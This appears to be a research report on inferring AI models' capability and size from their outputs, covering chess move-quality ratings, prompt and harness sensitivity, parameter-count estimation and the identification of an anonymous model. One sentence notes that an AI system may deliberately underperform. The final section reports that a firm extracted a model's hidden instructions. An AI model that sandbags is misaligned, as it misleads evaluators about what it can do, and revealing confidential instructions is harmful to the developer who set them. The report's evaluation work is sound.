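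When several graders mark one essay, the many-facet model treats their marks as separate evidence about the writer's ability, although they all depend on the same essay, which may be unusually good or bad for that writer. In the hierarchical rater model, which Patterson used in a version by DeCarlo, Kim and Johnson, ability affects the quality of each essay, and each grader perceives that quality with some error. Extra graders make the essay's quality more certain, but the writer's ability remains uncertain until there are more essays.

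An outside evaluator can create the overlap that these statistical models need by mixing an unreleased system's published outputs with public models' answers to the same tasks, removing the labels, and having every grader mark the whole collection. A grader who is consistently harsh or lenient would then affect every system's marks equally, which wouldn't change the comparison. AI judges can do this grading for little money, but they share errors, which violates the assumption that graders err independently. If the only graders are the company's own experts, and they have marked nothing else, the evaluator can't separate their leniency from the system's ability. A formal proof checker avoids this problem because it applies the same rules to every proof.

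### Estimating chess strength from moves

Researchers can test passive observation in chess by comparing estimates from old game records with ratings obtained in another way. The standard Elo rating is based on game results and works much like the Rasch model, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. About 174 rating points correspond to one logit.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, estimated chess players' strength from the quality of their moves. They collected over 6,000 tournament games between players with nearly equal ratings, at levels from 1600 to 2700. Each level in each period supplied roughly 5,000 to 25,000 positions. The chess program Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 possible moves in each position, which took six to eight hours of computing per game. The researchers left out the first eight turns, repeated positions and positions in which one side was more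 than three pawns ahead.

Their model predicts how often a player will choose each move. Let δ be the gap in value between a move and the best one, scaled so that a given gap counts for less when one side is well ahead. Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, s, is smaller for players who notice small differences between moves, and consistency, c, is larger for players who avoid poor moves more reliably. If p₀ is the chance of playing the best move, the chance p of playing another move is

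p = p₀^(1/y), where y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

and the chances of all the moves add up to 1.

Suppose a level chess position has only two moves worth considering, and one is worse by a fifth of a pawn. When fitted to players rated 2700, the model predicts that they will choose the worse move 26% of the time. When fitted to players rated 1600, it predicts 33%. If the move is worse by a whole pawn, the predictions fall to 11% and 21%. A single move is therefore very weak evidence of a player's strength, so the method needs many moves.

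Across whole games, players rated 2700 chose the program's top-ranked move 56% of the time, compared with 43% for players rated 1600. The fitted sensitivity improved fairly steadily with rating. Players with the same rating had nearly the same sensitivity in the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s, which suggests that ratings had not inflated.

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, turned the method into a rating with a margin of error. After fitting s and c to a player's moves, Regan calculates the average error a player with those values would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. A formula converts this error into an Elo rating. Using the same set for everyone makes it possible to compare players who faced different positions. The table shows the wider of Regan's two ranges, in which the calculated margin is multiplied by 1.4 to allow for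 faults in the model.

| Games | Moves | Elo rating (average for groups) | Estimate from moves | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournaments of the highest categories | 51,962 | 2760 | 2742 | 2721–2762 |
| World championship matches since 1972 | 20,934 | 2734 | 2735 | 2703–2767 |
| Corus tournament, 2007 | 5,095 | 2717 | 2763 | 2697–2829 |
| Anatoly Karpov, 1978 title match | 1,141 | 2725 | 2722 | 2596–2848 |
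| Susan Polgar, 1996 women's title match | 329 | 2550 | 2728 | 2490–2966 |
| Hou Yifan, 2011 women's title match | 283 | 2578 | 2971 | 2801–3142 |

The method was very accurate for large groups of games but imprecise for individual events. Regan rated 31 strong players at the 2011 Canadian Open using 195 to 400 moves for each, with margins of error from about 200 to 540 points in either direction. The estimates had a standard deviation of 218 points, compared with 92 for the players' Canadian ratings. Hou's rating in the table is well below the estimated range, so either Hou played exceptionally well in that match or the range is still too narrow.

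Regan counts about 30 important moves per game, so ten games supply roughly 300. Ten wins and losses against equally strong opponents would determine a rating to within 1.24 logits, or about 215 points. For a sample of this size, the moves seem no more informative than the results. But rating a player from moves doesn't require knowing the opponents' ratings, so Regan could estimate that Paul Morphy, who played in the 1850s, had a strength of 2344 in 59 important games.

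### Ratings from a single game

Newer methods learn the relation between moves and ratings from very large collections of games. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a neural network on 80% of 1.2 million games from the website Lichess and tested it on the rest. Its estimate of a player's rating from one game was off by 182 points on average, compared with 346 if every player was assigned the average rating. The error rose to 239 points without the clock times, which show how long players thought about their moves. Developers seldom publish comparable information with an AI system's outputs.

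An average error of 182 points, about one logit, is impressive for a single game. That accuracy depends partly on the test players resembling the training players, whose average rating was 1514. In a game between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network estimated their ratings as 1459 and 1460. Omori and Tadepalli point out that the training data contained few games at that level. An evaluator who relies on data from weaker public models could underestimate an unreleased AI system in the same way.

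Other studies find that one game gives only a rough estimate of a player's skill. The models in *Predicting Chess Player Rating Based on a Single Game* (2023) were 79.3% accurate when they only had to tell the lowest-rated players from the highest-rated, and less accurate when the brackets were wider. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used only the first eight moves by each side and placed players in the correct one of seven skill groups up to 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Accuracy is much higher with more games. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) cites an earlier method that predicted players' ranks with over 80% accuracy from 15 games of Go or 26 of chess.

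### Why chess is a favourable case

The record of a chess game includes every move, so it shows the blunders as well as the brilliant moves. A player can't try a position a hundred times and submit the best attempt. Some old games are lost, but the record of each surviving game is complete. The closest equivalent for AI is a complete log of an agent's work, including its failed steps. A published proof typically leaves out the failed attempts that came before it.

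Chess programs also provide the equivalent of a difficulty rating and an answer key, because they show how much better the best move is than the alternatives and how bad a mistake was. No program can do this for most research problems, where even experts may not know which approaches would have worked. Automatic software tests come closer, but they usually check only the finished program.

The evaluator can also normally assume that both players want to win, so a bad move is evidence of limited skill or too little time to think. An AI system, however, may give a wrong answer because it was told to be brief or because it is deliberately underperforming.

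Even in chess, the method has trouble when the player is as strong as the judge. Regan and Haworth estimated Rybka 3's rating at about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used. But Regan's formula would give a rating of 3571 to a player who always chose Rybka's preferred move, because it would count no errors. A player who saw further than Rybka would sometimes lose points for choosing better moves. In chess, a stronger program can solve this problem, but there may be no judge stronger than the AI system being assessed.

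A chess rating also measures only chess. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rated 39 AI models from the results of games against each other, with the weakest model set at 0, so the ratings aren't comparable with human ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1459 (95% interval 1422 to 1496), while Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models overall, scored 1315 (1275 to 1352). Gemini averaged about 11,500 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per turn and Claude about 2,200, so some of the gap may reflect how much computation each model used on a move.

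## Controlled studies of prompts, settings and human editing

A published output rarely comes with a full account of the prompt, the settings and any human edits behind it. Researchers can measure how much each of these affects the output by changing one at a time while keeping the model fixed.

The Rasch model can roughly convert the results into differences in ability. If all the tasks are equally hard, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% corresponds to a gain of 0.41 logits, and raising it from 85% to 95% corresponds to a gain of 1.21. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the same rise requires a larger change in ability, so these conversions are somewhat low.

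### The wording of the question

Jo and Wilson treat every evaluation as an inference from scores to a quantity that nobody observes, so the evaluator has to start with a theory of how that quantity produces scores. Classical test theory, the older alternative to IRT, assumes that a score is a true value plus random errors that average out to zero. The wording effects described earlier can break this assumption. A benchmark's author tends to write every question in a similar style, so the effects can shift scores in the same direction instead of canceling out. In the IRT version of their theory, Jo and Wilson add the wording effect directly to the chance of success given by the two-parameter model.

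One study tested seven small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on eight tasks. For each question, it compared the result for the original wording with the average over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different score. The direction was unpredictable. For example, on a rhyming task, the original wording understated one Llama model's ability and overstated that of a Qwen model and a Gemma model.

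The 15-point gaps mentioned earlier came from these small models. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which took only two of the tests, the largest gap was 8 points. GPT-4.1-mini scored 65% on the test with that gap, so 8 points is about 0.35 logits.

Like misjudged difficulties, wording effects do the most harm when all the outputs share them. If someone words each of ten prompts independently and without regard to the system's strengths, the usual standard error of 0.63 logits already includes the random variation from wording. But if one person writes all ten in a style that suits the system, the estimate shifts upward.

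Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked at individual questions as well as averages. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four tests, removed rewordings that failed automatic checks of meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models with random sampling switched off. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The last column is the share of questions whose verdict changed with the wording. On the first two tests, a change between a wrong answer and no answer also counts.

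| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy over wordings | Questions with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 8% |

Across all 13 models, average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points, while the share of questions with conflicting verdicts reached 47%. The averages moved little because the questions a model newly got wrong under a new wording were largely offset by others it newly got right. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from rewordings that changed the meaning, since human annotators agreed that the questions matched in only 92% to 98% of cases, but a stricter check left the conclusions unchanged. Larger models and models that reasoned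 at length before answering were more consistent. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current models are probably more consistent than the table suggests.

Earlier studies reported much larger effects. Faghih and colleagues cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which changes in formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring method. They gave seven models the same questions under 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. When they scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy on a school science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to about half a point when another language model judged whether the answers were right.

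This explains the most extreme swings in average scores, but individual answers still varied. Human graders checked one model's answers on each of the six tests, and all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. So a benchmark of several hundred questions can give a stable score even when getting a single question right depends heavily on the prompt.

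### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

Settings can matter far more than the wording of the prompt on long tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games that an AI agent must work out without instructions. It is scored by comparing the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%.

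OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one-sixth as many output tokens.

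OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found an even larger effect on OpenAI's next major model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves, with one that preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both on a set of games that is not fully public.

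| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effects of harness and effort depended on each other. Switching from the standard harness to the other raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort. Changing the effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by 3 in the other, where the model was already close to the maximum score. An outsider therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount for a good harness.

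Cost doesn't reliably indicate the settings either. In the standard harness, the run with no reasoning cost $49,791, while the run at maximum effort cost $26,098.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common interface for comparing models from different companies, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games using that harness. The other harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports results from both. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, accepts different settings for different companies "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

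### One model in several harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 may be an unusually sensitive test, because an agent that forgets what it has learned about a game has to start again. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, running ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating business records. A program checked separate parts of the finished work and gave partial credit. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores, out of 100, for five of the models.

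| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) | 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) | 8.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) | 9.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) | 39.2 |

For nine of the ten models, the difference was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. Qwen was the exception, partly because of problems with tool compatibility. Stronger models tended to vary less in average score, but the share of tasks on which they earned full credit still varied with the harness, by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.5 for GLM-5.3.

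Some of these differences are due to chance, since each model attempted each task only once per harness. If every average had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest of seven equally good harnesses would typically differ by about 4 points. But chance can't easily explain why Nanobot came last for six of the ten models. *OfficePrism* (2026) found similar differences on office tasks. Ten models ran in five harnesses with two sets of tools, and the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points.

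With only a handful of tasks, noise can be about as large as the effect of the harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's success rate by up to 27 points (four tasks). The noise in a single run was about 13 points (two tasks), and an outsider with ten outputs has even less evidence to work with.

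Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to see which conclusions the results could support. They used generalizability theory, as in the studies of school assessments, but with harnesses in place of graders. Let M be the variance in ability between models, T the variance from models suiting particular tasks, H the variance from models suiting particular harnesses, and E the remaining noise. If every model attempts n tasks in each of h harnesses, the reliability of the ranking of models is

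M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(nh))

As n grows, this rises toward M / (M + H/h). For example, if H is half of M, a test with one harness cannot exceed a reliability of 0.67, however many tasks it includes. Using three harnesses raises the limit to 0.86.

In the benchmark data, rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Published agent results can therefore be good evidence about a combination of model and harness but poor evidence about the model alone.

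The formula leaves out a harness's general quality, which cancels when every model uses the same harnesses but not when an outsider compares an unreleased model in its developer's own harness with public models in ordinary harnesses.

### Repeated prompts as repeated measurements

If one wording gives an unreliable result, an evaluator with access to the system can reword the prompt and treat the answers as repeated measurements. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* with language models that rate the quality of texts and images. They gave each model four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

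Their model reverses the usual roles. The piece of work takes the place of the test-taker, with its quality as the latent trait, and each version of the instructions takes the place of an item. The chance that a judge gives a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b(k))))

The quality θ is the same under all four versions. Each version has its own discrimination a and thresholds b(k), the quality levels at which higher ratings become likely. If one version produces lower ratings for everything, its estimated thresholds are higher and the quality estimates don't change. Choi and colleagues fix the zero point and unit by the usual convention.

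The method then checks each judge's consistency and reliability. A judge is consistent if its ratings sort the work about equally well under every version of the instructions. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. The image judges were reliable, with reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, but inconsistent. More detailed instructions often helped with text. For example, they cut GPT-4o's inconsistency in rating the naturalness of dialogue from 0.28 to 0.10, the highest acceptable value.

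Because several versions of the instructions jointly determine θ, it measures what the judge's ratings have in common across prompts, which is the true quality of the work plus any error that the prompts share. Choi and colleagues' claim that θ reflects a property of the work itself is therefore too strong. For example, if a judge overrates long summaries under every version of the instructions, that error becomes part of θ. If the shared error varies as much as the true quality and is unrelated to it, the correlation between θ and true quality can't exceed 0.71, however many prompts are used.

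The results suggest that this is a real problem. When GPT-4o rated the relevance of news summaries, it passed both checks easily, with an inconsistency of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.92. Yet its ratings had a correlation of only 0.51 with human ratings. (Errors in the human ratings could explain part of the gap.)

Reading an LLM judge's prompt may not reveal how well the judge will work. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that prompt features such as length, syntax and assigned role explained agreement between judges no better than random groupings of the prompts did.

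An answer key removes much of the ambiguity. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 open models grade pupils' science answers that experts had already labelled. They scored each grade as right or wrong against the expert labels and fitted a Rasch model, with grading ability as the trait and each pupil's answer as an item. They added a term for graders who did unusually well or badly on a particular question. Ability estimates from two halves of the answers had a correlation above 0.99.

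The graders did much worse on the hardest fifth of the answers. On one dataset, Gemma-3-12B graded 17% of these correctly and Llama-3.1-8B graded 2%. These figures exaggerate the fall, because answers were classed as hard based on whether the same models misgraded them. But the errors also followed a pattern. The harder the answers were, the more often graders labelled them partially correct.

Testing a system's capability with 20 wordings of one question, or with repeated attempts at one task, is no substitute for testing it with new questions. Jo and Wilson account for this in their margin of error by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers. Their adaptive test, which also used 20 rewordings per question, matched the precision of the full benchmark with 4% to 27% of the questions.

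### Choosing and editing outputs

People can improve a published result by rewording the prompt after a failure, choosing among several answers or correcting the final text. None of the experiments above included a human editor, but two give an idea of how much such help could add.

Faghih and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly under at least one wording. In some cases this added about 30 percentage points to the accuracy under the original wording, which is a gain of 1.4 logits if the model started at 50%. Someone who tried every wording and could recognize a correct answer would get the whole gain. Some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each wording gives the model another attempt.

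Without that knowledge, choosing the most common result across wordings usually lowered accuracy slightly. The change ranged from −4.7 to +3.8 points, depending on the model and test. The gain from selection therefore depends mainly on how well the person or program choosing can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The Harness-Bench results suggest how much editing could add. On the general tasks, 51% of attempts scored at least 0.80 out of 1, but only 26% earned full credit. An editor who fixed every attempt that scored at least 0.80, and no others, would almost double the share earning full credit, an increase of 1.1 logits. This figure is hypothetical, because a real editor would miss some faults and could also rescue some weaker attempts.

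Some of those repairs would be very small. In one task about reviewing expense claims, 64 of 70 combinations of model and harness got the main rulings right, but 21 left out a policy exception that one of the cases required. An editor could fix the omission by adding a single reference.

This makes the amount of edited text a poor measure of the editor's contribution. Suppose a proof has 100 lines and one of them is false. An editor who corrects that line changes 1% of the text and makes the proof correct. Another editor might rewrite all 100 lines for clarity without changing whether the proof is correct. A perfect detector of human writing would report 1% in the first case and 100% in the second.

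No detector can be perfect when it has only the finished text, because a corrected line may be exactly what the model would have written on another attempt. An evaluator who knows a detector's error rates can still bound the share of passages that were edited, using the same formula as for a fallible judge. Suppose the detector flags 30% of the passages, and it catches at least 80% of the edited ones and clears at least 90% of the others. The true edited share is then between 22% and 37.5%. But these error rates have to come from edited and unedited text by the same system, and an outsider has no such collection for an unreleased system. A draft saved before the editing would be much more useful, since the evaluator could score both versions.

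### When conditions can look like progress

Many differences between models are smaller than these effects. In Harness-Bench, eight of the ten models had best scores within 5 points of each other, but changing the harness moved every model's score by at least 5 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, whereas papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful advances.

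On ARC-AGI-3, the effect of settings can be compared with the differences between successive models from one company. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. The 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained from two settings are more than three times its lead over GPT-5.5, but less than half of its gap to Astra.

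Even that larger gap can disappear if the conditions are unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, and Astra scored 38.6% in the standard harness at medium effort. An outsider who saw only a score of 38% could not tell which of the two models had produced it. (The match is partly a coincidence, because the two scores come from different sets of games and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public ones.)

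Human editing could make an older model look like a newer one when the older model often comes close to a correct answer and the editor knows how to finish it. This is much less plausible when the missing step is a discovery that no available expert could have supplied. In that case, even a heavily edited proof is good evidence that the system contributed something new.

Editing can also hide progress. Suppose an older system solves 50% of a set of tasks by itself and a newer one solves 73%, a difference of one logit. If an editor adds 3 logits to both, their success rates become 95% and 98%. With ten outputs from each, there is about an even chance that both records are perfect and the evaluator sees no difference between them.

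## Probing closed and anonymous models

Anyone can send questions to a commercial AI model, even if its developer says nothing about its size or training. Researchers have used this access to estimate the size of closed models, and users have tried to work out who made anonymous models and how capable they are. An evaluator who has only published outputs can't choose the questions, and so should expect at least as much trouble in cases where these efforts fail.

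### Estimating size from factual knowledge

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Better training can improve reasoning without adding parameters, but no amount of reasoning will produce the founding year of an obscure museum. The model has to store that fact, and earlier research suggests that each parameter can hold roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, therefore estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. The first version, from April 2026, worked as follows:

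1. Collect 1,400 factual questions. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and a very hard one asks what body of water a minor river in northern Russia flows into.
2. Sort the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six models of increasing size. The smallest model can answer the questions in the first tier, the next model is the first to answer those in the second, and so on. None of the six can answer those in the seventh.
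3. Give a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Average the points within each tier, then average the seven tiers.
4. Fit a straight line relating this score to the logarithm of size, using 89 open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, so their sizes are known. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.
5. Use the line to convert a closed model's score into a size.

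With N as the number of parameters in billions, the fitted line was

score = 0.132 + 0.147 log₁₀(N)

A model ten times as large therefore scores about 15 points higher on the 100-point scale. Using the formula to estimate size from a score magnifies errors, because a five-point difference in score more than doubles the estimated size. GPT-5.5 scored about 72 with extended reasoning, which implied 9.7 trillion parameters, six times as many as the largest model used to fit the formula.

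Ordinary benchmarks are worse for this purpose. At a fixed size, open-weight models have gained about two points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so a high score may just mean the model is recent. On Li's questions, the gain at a fixed size was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This supports using older models to calibrate newer ones, but only within the range of sizes Li could check.

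### How the scoring rule changed the estimates

Two outside researchers soon reran the analysis and found that the code raised every negative tier score to zero, even though the paper allowed a model to score below zero on a tier.

This floor mainly raises the scores of small models that guess. Suppose such a model has tier scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9. Its average is −0.19 without the floor and 0.20 with it. A large model with only one slightly negative tier gains almost nothing. The floor therefore narrows the score gap between small and large models and flattens the line, so the same lead in score implies a much larger lead in size.

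Removing the floor cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion. The researchers also removed 131 questions, mostly because several people or places shared the name in the question. With both changes, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion, with or without extended reasoning. This was below the original 90% prediction interval for the 9.7 trillion estimate, which ran from 3.2 to 29 trillion. That interval accounted for how far known models scattered around the line, but not for how the line could change under another reasonable scoring rule.

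One argument for keeping the floor is that it made the method better at predicting the sizes of known models. Removing it reduced the share of variation in scores that the line explained (R²) from 92% to 82%, and widened the prediction interval from a factor of 3 in each direction to a factor of almost 6. The two researchers took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably measure closed models, and tried other combinations of scoring rule and calibration models. These produced estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

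In the revised paper, Li credits the re-analysis and drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, which changed individual estimates for leading models by less than 5%, and calibrated the line on 93 models. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

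The revision also shows what the estimates would be with a penalty. The table keeps the floor wherever there is one.

| Points for a wrong answer | R² on known models | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 5.3 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| −0.5 | 0.935 | 5.2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| −1 | 0.934 | 5.7 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
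| −2 | 0.920 | 5.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

GPT-4.1 appears four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 under the first rule and slightly smaller under the last. GPT-4.1 almost never declines to answer, so a penalty lowers its score for every bad guess, while Claude declines more often. The line fits the known models about equally well in every row, so the fit doesn't show which rule is right. In some cases, it also doesn't show whether to use the floor. With a half-point penalty and no floor, the R² is 0.905 and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 2.2 trillion. With no penalty, the R² is 0.910 and the estimate is more than twice as large.

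### Refusals and extrapolation

Without a penalty, a model that knows an answer but declines to give it scores the same as one that doesn't know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. On Li's line, the gap in scores would correspond to a 22-fold difference in size and put Sonnet 4 at about 50 billion parameters. Li assumes that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as the older model, and so attributes most of the gap to the refusals. Li treats size estimates for models that refuse this often as lower bounds.

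The method works better within the range of the known models. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), provides another check, because Li did not use it to fit the line. Li estimated its size at about 1 trillion parameters, and Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* gives the actual size as 744 billion. But some errors were large even within this range, such as an estimate of about 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Extended reasoning raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the study, by 17 points, as much as Li's line predicts from making the model 12 times as large.

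Li has only two calibration points above 1 trillion parameters and none above 1.6 trillion. The straight line can't continue forever, since it would reach a perfect score at about 58 trillion parameters. Li expects accuracy on each tier to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, and the average of seven such curves is close to a straight line only over a limited range. The estimate is too low if the average is already flattening at the size of GPT-5.5, and too high if the makers of the largest closed models train them more thoroughly on obscure facts.

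The 90% interval assumes that the line holds beyond the known models, but a good fit to those models doesn't show that it does. Li's method is also hard to apply to published outputs, because a proof or a program rarely shows how many obscure facts a system knows.

### Lower bounds from memorized texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates only a lower bound, a size that the model almost certainly exceeds. The method prompts the model with fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, and tests whether it can supply the next word. Nearly every developer's training data should contain these texts, and larger models tend to memorize more of them and so do better.

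Nikolić measures accuracy for each text and fragment length, both directly and relative to accuracy on four obscure texts. This gives 444 numbers for each model. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most, reduces them to a single score z. For 19 open-weight models of known size, the best-fitting curve was

size in billions = 41.18 × exp(0.62z)

When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of that model's true size. Halving the estimate therefore gives a plausible lower bound.

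Nikolić gets a second bound by comparing the target with each known model. If the target does better than a known model by more than chance would explain, Nikolić infers that the target is larger than that model. The test treats each text as one observation, because results for different fragments of the same text are related. The final bound is the higher of the two.

The 19 known models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nikolić argues that such a model can't show more capacity than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so a lower bound should still hold. It did hold for all 16 open-weight mixtures tested. If those 16 are representative, we can be 95% confident that the bounds hold for at least 83% of such models. But before halving,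 the estimate for WizardLM-2 8x22B was 302 billion parameters, well above the true 176 billion, which casts some doubt on the argument.

The bounds are often far too low to help much in estimating a model's size. They ranged from 11% to 86% of the true parameter count, and a higher bound didn't always mean a larger model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has 1 trillion parameters but a bound of 111 billion, lower than the 151 billion for the much smaller WizardLM model. The comparison test also can't give a bound above 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model available.

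For closed models, Nikolić's bounds include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4 and 111 billion for GPT-4.1. The bound for Sonnet 4 is eight times the size that Li's line implies, which supports the view that refusals hid much of what the model knew. The two methods also rank the models differently. Nikolić's estimate for Opus 4.6, before halving, is seven times the one for GPT-4.1, while Li's estimate is higher for GPT-4.1 than for Opus 4.6. Neither company has disclosed the sizes, so outsiders can't tell which method is more accurate.

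Even these loose bounds required about 123,000 prompts per model. The model must also answer without extended reasoning, because reasoning could raise its accuracy even though its size stays the same. If a developer removed the famous texts from a model's memory, for instance to avoid copyright disputes, the bound would be lower but still valid.

### Who made Ox Alpha

On August 20, 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It was free, accepted images and video, and could process about a million tokens of text at once. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, called it "very impressive".

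Asking the model who made it was no use. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a marketing firm's blog post, shows how the firm got the model to reveal its hidden instructions, which told it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organization. Users had to rely on indirect clues:

- Token counts. Model families divide text into tokens in different ways. Ox Alpha's counts for the same prompts were nearly identical to those of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, apart from a fixed difference that hidden instructions could explain.
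- Error messages. Invalid settings produced errors like those from GLM-5.3.
- Habits of writing. With random sampling turned off, some of its answers resembled GLM-5.3's.

DEJAN compared writing using file compression. If two texts share many phrases, compressing them together produces a file only slightly larger than compressing one alone. For example, if each text compresses to 10 kilobytes, a combined file of 13 kilobytes suggests much more similarity than one of 18. DEJAN concluded that Ox Alpha was a GLM model, although many people had suspected it was Google's Gemini.

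By August 24, the most popular guess was that Ox Alpha belonged to Z.ai's GLM-5 family, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). Since GLM-5.3 worked mainly with text, some users guessed that Ox Alpha was an unreleased version that could also handle images.

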